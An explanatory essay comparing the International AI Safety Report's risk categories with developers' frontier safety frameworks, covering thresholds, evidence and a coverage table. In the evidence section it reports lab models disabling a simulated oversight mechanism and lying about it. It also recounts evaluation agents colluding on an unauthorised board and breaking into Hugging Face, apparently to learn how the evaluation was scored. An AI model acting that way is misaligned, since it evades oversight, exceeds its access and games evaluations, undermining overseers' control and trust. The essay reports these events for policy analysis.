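# The International AI Safety Report's list of AI risks and what developers' safety frameworks take from it

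## What the report and the developers' safety frameworks are

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as large language models and the agents that developers build on them. Its writers ask what these systems can do, what harm could come of them and how people can limit it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work. An interim report came out in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and another in February 2026. (The writers call the 2026 report the second edition, leaving the interim one out of the count.)

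A safety framework is a document an AI developer publishes to state which severe risks it assesses in its most capable models and what it will do about them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

The International AI Safety Report, written by Yoshua Bengio's team, lists AI risks for policymakers. A developer's safety framework also lists AI risks, but the developer compiles that list for its own use, and it binds nobody else.

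### Who writes the report

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries represented there, including China and the United States, agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the most advanced AI, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio's team would summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

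In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out a short list of procedures for the first report. The Chair makes the final decisions on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Each nation represented at Bletchley nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, and the United Nations nominates another. The panel comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the Chair decides, so no government can remove text from the report. Members who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

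The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* had 96 contributing experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (Bengio, 2025). Bengio thanked the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence. That independence covers the report's content, but British officials still do much of the administration. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright.

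More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. In announcing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) put the number of countries that nominated panel members at 29, one fewer than the year before. The missing country is the United States, which had a Department of Commerce official on the 2025 panel but has no nominee on the 2026 list. The home government of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore has no representative on the panel.

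OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 report. Eight of the twelve developers that had published a safety framework by December 2025 are on the list of reviewers. If one of those eight leaves a risk out of its framework, it is unlikely to have done so because it didn't know about the report.

The International AI Safety Report may not make recommendations, so Bengio and colleagues describe at some length how companies choose the risks they test for, but do not advise any company on which risks to choose. A developer that disregards their list is therefore not going against their advice.

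### Three groups of risks and two meanings of "systemic"

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing scam messages. Malfunctions can cause harm without anyone intending it, as when a chatbot gives misleading advice about a medicine. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy. If thousands of firms use AI for work they once gave to junior writers, people starting out in that trade will find fewer jobs, even if every firm acts lawfully and every system works.

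The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently from the International AI Safety Report, as the report notes in a footnote. Under the Act, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, including harm from misuse and loss of control. An attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to make would be a systemic risk under the Act, but the report classes it as malicious use. When a developer tells European regulators that it assesses systemic risks, it may therefore mean weapons and cyberattacks. A reader who applies the report's definition, which covers effects on jobs, will wrongly conclude that the company has expressed concern about them.

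A related term is structural risk, which means a risk that arises from incentives and interactions among many people, firms and systems rather than from a single misuse or failure. Competition between developers is one example. Bengio and colleagues observe that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. If each company trims its safety testing a little because its rivals have done so, the whole industry ends up less careful than any one company would have chosen to be, and no single company is the cause. Structural risks overlap with systemic risks in the report's sense, since the loss of junior jobs fits both descriptions. But the race between developers can do damage before their systems are in wide use, so the terms are not identical.

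### Where safety frameworks come from

METR, a research non-profit that studies the safety of the most advanced models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. Most other frameworks came after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies, including Amazon and China's Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary promises (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

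The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains those promises. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the signatory planned to keep its models below them. Each signatory also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep it below the thresholds.

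The governments left each company to decide which risks count as severe, although Bengio's interim report, presented at the same summit, contained a list of risks. The thresholds in the commitments are for severe risks. Societal risks appear in a separate passage, where the signatories promise to prioritise research on them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them were among the sixteen original signatories in Seoul. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) were not on the list.

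Developers now also have legal reasons to write such documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

### How a tracked category works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the term "Tracked Category" for a capability area that OpenAI monitors for new risks of severe harm. Here the term also applies to other developers, and means a risk or capability that a developer names in its framework and ties to tests, thresholds and required safeguards. Biological weapons are the most familiar example. The worry is usually that a model could help novices, meaning people with basic technical training who could not make such a weapon unaided.

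The developer begins with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how its AI model could lead to a particular harm. For example, a novice might want to produce a known biological agent. Published information exists, but the novice lacks the practical judgement to follow it and to notice when something has gone wrong. An AI model that supplied this judgement could make an attempt succeed that would otherwise fail. Writing down the steps shows the developer where its model would make a difference, and so what to measure.

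Testers then measure performance on related tasks, because they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. In an uplift trial, novices work on such a task with the model's help, and the testers compare their results with those of novices who worked without it. Developers also ask the model questions written by biology experts and compare its answers with those of human specialists. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, a public set of biology questions, and a check on how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

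The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so it cannot excuse a new model by saying that last year's chatbots already gave the same help. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without human intervention once someone had connected it to the right equipment.

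Crossing the threshold triggers the required safeguard. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to apply security controls during development. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Bengio and colleagues call such a rule an "if-then commitment". In their example, a developer that finds its model can meaningfully assist novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons must add tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

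The tests rarely show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 several developers applied the stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that further evaluation would show the models to be over a threshold. The evidence was firmer in September 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in any category. OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework by then (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the wording of these thresholds may change.

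*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks and mainly criticises their vagueness, because outsiders often cannot predict what a company will decide or tell afterwards whether it kept its promises. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Bengio and colleagues add that there are no standardised external audits and that AI developers, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. Even so, critics can hold a company to a threshold in a way they cannot with a general expression of concern.

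### Citing, adopting and tracking

A developer could use an outside list of risks in several ways, which require different levels of commitment. Citing it requires the least. A company might mention the 2026 report in a footnote, as evidence that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, and change nothing about its own tests. A company that adopts the report's categories also organises its own list by them, so its framework might have a heading for malfunctions or for labour-market risks. Tracking a risk requires the most, because the company has to build every step from the threat model to the required safeguard and accept that a bad result could delay a product.

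A company can do any of these without the others. It can even name a risk in its framework without tracking it. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks but not in Cohere's, although Cohere lists illegal discrimination among the harms it considers.

Frameworks often match the report's list of risks without citing it, which makes its influence hard to trace. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks in 2023, before Bengio's team had published any version of the report. The governments at Bletchley had also already singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier AI risks, and both developers and the report's writers could draw on that. If the report and a framework both include biological weapons, that is therefore weak evidence that the developer took the idea from the report. A citation would be better evidence, as would a category that a developer added to its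 framework only after the report had listed it.

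## How the report's list of risks was made and how it changed

Bengio's team built on earlier work. Researchers had been dividing the risks of AI into misuse, failure and a broader category for about five years before the interim report came out in May 2024. The team's list shrank from thirteen hazards in the 2024 and 2025 editions to eight in 2026.

### Where the three groups came from

In 2019 most writers on AI policy divided the risks into misuse and accidents, which correspond roughly to the report's malicious use and malfunctions. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this the prevailing approach and argued that it missed a great deal.

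Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people who divide risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Their remedies then also focus on a single agent, such as punishing the criminal or finding a more careful engineer. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations the danger would stay about the same even if any one agent changed. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

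Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. On one interpretation of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to enormous harm even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

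Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed adding a structural perspective, which includes examining how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions. For example, by improving data analysis, AI might let one nuclear power track another's missile submarines. The other power, afraid of losing its deterrent, might then escalate first in a crisis, even if AI took no part in the fighting. They also gave monopolistic markets, labour displacement and the erosion of privacy as economic examples. Bengio's team later put all three under systemic risks.

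The structural perspective also covers how existing pressures change what people do with AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. A new chief executive was also reportedly considering cutting the project. Market and career pressures therefore led to what looked like a plain accident.

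By November 2019, "systemic" was in use for this third kind of risk. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) applied the term to risks that stem from neither accidents nor malicious use. It pointed to the financial sector for lessons and counted the race between AI developers as itself a systemic risk.

The closest match to the report's scheme is *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a July 2023 policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. It sorts nine risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. The unreliability risks are discrimination, misinformation and privacy violations (counted as one risk), and accidents, which Maham and Küspert thought could become catastrophic as models gained agency. Misuse covers cybercrime, biosecurity threats and politically motivated misuse. The systemic risks are the centralisation of economic power, disruption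 from adopting AI faster than society can adapt, and "ideological homogenization", in which a few developers write their own values into models that everybody uses.

Ten months later, the interim report from Bengio's team had almost the same three groups, but with "malfunctions" in place of unreliability. The two lists match well on misuse and malfunctions, and less well on systemic risks. Unlike Maham and Küspert, the interim report had headings for the environment and copyright but none for ideological homogenisation.

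The risk chapter of the 2026 report introduces the three groups without crediting anybody, but some of the report's contributors probably knew the earlier schemes. Dafoe was an informal reviewer of that edition, and so was Ben Garfinkel, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe had thanked for his help in 2019 and who belonged to the writing group for the 2025 report. Interface, as the Stiftung is now called, was among the civil society reviewers. The earlier schemes were also easy to find. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of published risk classifications, cites Maham and Küspert's brief. None of this proves that the team borrowed the scheme, since a division into bad actors, faulty systems and side effects is easy to reinvent. By contrast, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe when it defines structural risks.

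Bengio's team includes only half of the structural perspective in the report's third group, systemic risks. The pressures on developers, such as those on Uber's engineers, fall outside the team's definition of systemic risk, and the team discusses them elsewhere in each edition.

### The hazards in each edition

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed thirteen hazards, and the 2025 report kept all of them. The table shows each hazard under its section heading.

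| Group | 2024 interim report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
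| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
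| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section; single points of failure moved to the chapter on risk management |
| Systemic risks | Environment | Environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Privacy | No section |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Copyright infringement | No section |
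| Systemic risks | No section | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

Between 2024 and 2025, the list changed mostly in wording. The 2026 report keeps seven of the thirteen hazards, drops six and adds one. It drops five of the six systemic hazards but keeps all those under malicious use. The malicious use section on manipulation used to be about public opinion and now covers influence over people in general, including users whom a chatbot flatters or misleads with no political purpose.

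The dropped subjects still appear in the 2026 report, but in other roles. Bengio and colleagues discuss electricity to ask whether a power shortage could slow AI progress, and conclude that it probably won't before the end of the decade. They cite a projection that AI computation will use about as much power as Austria or Finland by 2026, and an estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. They list copyright among the things that a developer may hide by not disclosing its training data. Privacy and bias each appear only as an example in a table of reliability failures. In the privacy example, an AI agent sends a user's private image to an outside tool.

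Single points of failure moved to section 3.1, which describes ten challenges that make AI hard to govern. A few models, most of them from the United States and China, now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can spread through all the products built on the same model. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because systems developed separately seem to come to process information in similar ways. The argument is just as serious in section 3.1 as it would be in the risk chapter, but it gets only a few paragraphs among the reasons why other risks are hard to manage, while each hazard in the risk chapter gets its own section on evidence gaps, mitigations and challenges for policymakers.

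The interim report's risk chapter had a section on technical and societal "cross-cutting risk factors". The 2025 report has no such section and instead discusses technical and societal challenges in its chapter on risk management. The 2026 report also puts competition between developers in section 3.1, under market failures, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have called it a cause of risk.

### Why the 2026 list is shorter

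Bengio writes in the foreword to the 2026 report that the team narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation" to emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics that the 2025 report covered but the 2026 report does not. The footnote doesn't mention market concentration or the global divide in research.

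The main reason Bengio and colleagues give is what they call the evidence dilemma, which is that AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They say the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited, and that a careful review of the evidence is most useful there. They also cite the Bletchley governments' declaration that particular safety risks arise at the frontier, and they wanted to complement other work on the broader effects of AI, in particular that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

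The division of labour with the UN seems to me to explain most of the cuts to the list. The Bletchley Declaration is a weak justification for them, because it also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, and Bengio's team had written two editions with the longer list under the same mandate. The focus on poorly understood risks at the frontier is a better reason, but it doesn't fully match which risks were kept and which were cut. The report kept fake sexual images, although many of the tools that make them are free or cheap and need no expertise, and although it lists AI-generated media among the subjects with robust evidence. It dropped environmental risks, although the largest training runs are at the frontier by definition.

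Other researchers have used "systemic risk" to cover far more than two hazards. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which catalogues how academic papers describe such risks, includes environmental damage, failures of governance, and the concentration of military, economic or political power. It also has a category for large-scale harm to animals and the creation of AI that can suffer.

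Some people who presented the 2026 report seem to have missed the change. India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the edition reviews wider impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power", but no section covers concentration of power. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an article on the launch, says that the report describes the full range of risks from general-purpose AI. But Bengio and colleagues say that their risk chapter is not exhaustive, and that a hazard's inclusion does not mean that it is likely or severe.

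Because of this change, a developer that compares its safety framework with the 2026 report will find fewer gaps than it would have found with the 2025 report, even if the framework is the same.

### Hazards that fit more than one group

The report sorts risks into three groups according to whether somebody intended harm, whether a system failed, and whether the harm comes from how widely society uses AI. These criteria are separate, so a single case can meet more than one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the groups only as a structured way to think about different mechanisms of harm.

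Privacy risks can fit into several categories. Maham and Küspert put them under unreliability, because a model may reveal true information that should have stayed private. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated the erosion of privacy as a structural risk, because AI makes personal data easier to collect and more profitable. The 2025 report listed privacy under systemic risks, but the 2026 report classes its remaining privacy example as a malfunction. If a stalker asked a chatbot to piece together somebody's address, that would be malicious use.

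All three editions list manipulation under malicious use, and the 2026 edition says its section on manipulation is mainly about deliberate misuse. But the section also covers companion chatbots that developers have optimised to hold users' attention, and that can unintentionally foster dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. It discusses the slow loss of public trust in information, which is a systemic effect, and notes that an AI system that people had lost control of might manipulate them to escape oversight.

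Loss of control is even harder to classify. The 2026 report counts it as a malfunction, but someone could also direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from a passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that their control weakens. It discusses the passive kind partly under human autonomy, which it groups with the systemic risks.

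Negligence is also hard to classify. A developer that skips its tests and releases a dangerous product doesn't intend harm, but "accident" sounds too kind. In a discussion of the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter took the post to mean that much of the risk of human extinction ("x-risk") comes from events that are negligent but not intended, and so fall between the two categories. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people do attach blame to the word "accident" when a company deploys a product, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" was the word that removed blame, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Both have a point, and the report's scheme has no separate category for negligence, because "malfunction" describes what the system did and not the conduct of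 the people who released it.

The overlaps cause little trouble for readers of the report, since the hazards have their own sections and the writers cross-reference them. The overlaps matter more to someone deciding who should act. A developer can test for a privacy leak before release if the leak is a malfunction, but no test of a single model will find a systemic erosion of privacy.

### How good the evidence is, and what has happened since

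Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and some of it was going out of date as the report appeared. They had met the same problem with the 2025 report. They finished writing it on 5 December 2024, and before it was published in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that were far ahead of anything they had been able to consider. Bengio added a note at the front saying that one of the results had been beyond what many experts, including himself, thought within reach. The team later issued shorter Key Updates between the full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risks. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) followed in November and covered a year's developments in risk management and technical safeguards.

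The evidence in the 2026 report is strongest on harms that have already happened, though nobody knows how common they are. Criminals have cloned voices and faces to talk victims into transferring money. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Most of the other evidence comes from incident databases and journalists, and victims are often too embarrassed to report fraud. Unreliable systems have also misdiagnosed patients and invented legal precedents. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

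For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but much weaker evidence about the effect of that use. An increase in recorded attacks might mean that AI is helping attackers, or that defenders have become better at detecting them. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used AI to automate 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that a general-purpose AI system had carried out from start to finish.

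Manipulation by AI is well studied in the laboratory. In one experiment with 1,242 participants, people changed their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking to another person. In a study of 2,190 people, a conversation with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months. There is far less evidence of manipulation outside the laboratory. Only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is AI-generated, and propaganda usually costs more to distribute than to write. The experiments show how AI can affect people who have agreed to talk with it, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would affect an election.

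The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is indirect because uplift trials have to use harmless stand-in tasks. Early trials, which had small samples and used weaker models, found little or no effect. A more recent trial found that AI helped participants substantially compared with the internet alone. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. There is still disagreement about how far the need for equipment, materials and practical skill would stop a novice.

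The findings on the two systemic hazards, employment and autonomy, are early and mixed. Studies disagree about whether AI has reduced employment, and the clearest signs concern young workers. As for autonomy, clinicians who had worked with AI support for three months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. OpenAI's own data suggest that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. That figure does not show that chatbots made anyone ill, and the report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Companion chatbots have made some users lonelier in some studies and less lonely in others.

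Loss of control had the weakest evidence of the eight risks. Bengio and colleagues reasoned that it would require a system that is able to undermine human control, has a propensity to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Laboratory studies had produced some of these elements. Models that researchers had told to reach a goal at all costs disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Some models could tell when they were being tested. But the behaviour was crude, researchers usually caught it, and agents lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

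Much of that is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

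This was not loss of control by the report's definition, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. But it made three of the report's observations out of date. The report had said that evasion of oversight had been seen mainly in laboratory experiments, that evidence of collusion between agents was limited, and that no AI was known to have carried out an attack from start to finish by itself. OpenAI's finding in September that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold suggests that the report's account of cyberattacks in general is also out of date. Agents now also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas the 2026 report said they could reliably finish only tasks of about half an hour.

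The break-in also doesn't fit neatly into any one of the report's three groups. It was a cyberattack, which the report counts as malicious use, but no malicious person ordered it. A reader looking for this kind of incident in the 2026 report would have to combine the section on cyberattacks with the one on loss of control, and perhaps with the paragraphs on agents that fail together.

### Dissent inside the project and the UN's wider panel

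The interim report has a section headed "Differing views", as the project's rules on dissent allowed. The 2025 and 2026 reports have no such section and instead describe disagreement among experts in general on each hazard. They report, for instance, that some researchers find human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. These descriptions don't show whether any member of the panel objected to the shorter list. The panel may also have had less say in choosing the scope. Bengio thanked its members in 2024 for helping to shape the scope, while the 2026 report describes their contribution as technical feedback only.

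Some critics think that loss of control is too speculative for a scientific review. At the launch in February, Bengio answered that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but that early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models now made them impossible to deny altogether, Transformer reported.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, now covers the subjects that Bengio's team set aside. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025. Its forty members, two of them from the United States, serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Several other members, including Hoda Heidari and Bernhard Schölkopf, have also worked on Bengio's series as writers or advisers.

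The page that presents the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* divides the findings into seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
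- management, governance and reliability

These are areas of life and policy, with benefits as well as risks, and they are not divided by whether anyone meant harm. They again include the environment and the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries. The panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It also warns that training on the same few collections of data may favour dominant languages and perspectives, which is close to the homogenisation that Maham and Küspert feared in 2023.

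Both Bengio's team and the United Nations panel cover cyberattacks, labour markets, autonomy and the control of AI agents, so the team did not limit its list to risks the panel would leave out. The panel also may not cover everything the team dropped. Copyright and privacy appear in none of its seven headings, and the panel, too, says that it concentrates on some of the most pressing risks rather than all of them. It plans to publish thematic briefs during the year and another annual report in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027.

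## The published frameworks compared with the report

### Whether developers cite the report

Meta was one of the companies that reviewed the 2026 report before publication. Two months after the report came out, Meta published a new version of its own safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. The 44-page document never mentions the International AI Safety Report. The outside papers Meta cites are about testing. One defines a way to score a model over repeated attempts at a task, and two others use hacking exercises to measure what language models can do. Meta credits its choice of risks to its own experts and its contacts with governments, outside specialists and the wider AI community, none of whom it names.

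Meta could still have used Bengio's report in its threat modelling. Meta says it will add risks that it finds through this modelling, which it bases partly on literature reviews, and the report is a literature review. But an outsider can't tell whether Meta's staff used it.

This result applies to only one version of one company's framework. Finding out whether the other eleven developers' frameworks name the report would require searching each current text. A search for the report's name would still miss a company that borrowed the report's categories without credit, or one that cites the report in a research paper or in its published test results for a model.

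The first version of Meta's framework, dated 3 February 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, although the 2025 report had just come out with a section on loss of control. Meta added loss of control in 2026. It defines this as people losing the ability to steer, alter, confine or switch off AI systems capable of serious real-world effects, with no practical way to regain it, which is close to the report's definition. But Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver had similar entries before Meta, and EU law already counted loss of control among the risks it covers. Meta may have followed the report, its competitors or the regulators, but it credits only its own research and threat modelling.

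Developers can also influence the report, so if the report and a framework describe a risk in similar words, the wording may have come from the developer. The 2026 report's industry reviewers include Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI, but not Amazon, Magic, NVIDIA or xAI. Its chapter on risk management also uses the frameworks as sources. Some people work on both the report and the frameworks. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, led a chapter of the report. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which he wrote with Lily Stelling and others, discloses that SaferAI helped G42 to write its framework.

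### Eight hazards and twelve frameworks

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that the report and the frameworks classify risks differently. The report groups them mainly by source and impact, while developers group them by what a model can do and the threshold at which that ability becomes dangerous. For example, several developers track a model's ability to do the work of AI researchers, because it could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to check the results. The report's risk chapter has no section on automated AI research, since it is an ability that could lead to several kinds of harm.

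Any comparison therefore involves some judgement about which ability belongs to which hazard. The table below combines two surveys of the twelve frameworks, one by Bengio and colleagues and one published by METR in December 2025. Meta's row reflects its April 2026 version. The other rows describe the frameworks as of late 2025, and two are out of date because Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI has been rewriting its framework. "Part" means the developer names only a piece of the hazard or is still assessing it, and "unclear" means the two surveys disagree.

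| Developer | Criminal content | Manipulation | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical | Reliability | Loss of control | Labour market | Human autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | Part | Yes | No | Part | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Part | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Under study |
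| Microsoft | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | No |
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Magic | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| G42 | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Naver | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | Part | No | Part | No | Part | No | No | No |

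Eleven of the twelve developers cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks at least in part. Nine cover loss of control at least in part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon count as partial on loss of control because the surveys list only automated AI research or self-improvement for them. Microsoft counts as partial because it names advanced autonomy in general. No developer covers effects on the labour market.

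Summaries of the risks covered by G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, differ. METR lists only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, the two items in the passage it quotes from G42's initial list of capabilities to monitor. Bengio and colleagues also list a third category, "autonomous operation and advanced manipulation".

The frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA go beyond the report by including radiological and nuclear weapons. The report's section on weapons covers only biological and chemical ones.

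Bengio and colleagues briefly discuss what the frameworks omit. They observe that developers tend to focus on a subset of risks, and so put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. They do not list jobs or human autonomy among the omissions. Unlawful surveillance is not among the report's own eight hazards, because the report dropped its privacy section in 2026. Bengio and colleagues say elsewhere that layered safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less against systemic risks. For those risks, they refer readers to a section on making society more resilient.

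The promise developers made in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks explains their choices better than the strength of the evidence does. A fraud that costs one family its savings is well documented, but it isn't severe in the sense of that promise. Most of the frameworks cover loss of control, for which the report found the weakest evidence, while hardly any cover harms such as fraud, fake sexual images and unreliable answers, for which it found the firmest.

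The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gives the industry's account of why the frameworks are narrow. According to the Forum, many developers have comprehensive policies for a broad range of risks, and the frameworks add further scrutiny for the most severe ones. Microsoft's framework, for example, lets the company release low- or medium-risk models under the requirements of its separate Responsible AI Program. A "no" in the table therefore means only that the company left the hazard out of the document where it promised to publish thresholds. Its other policies may still cover the hazard.

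### What a "yes" can mean

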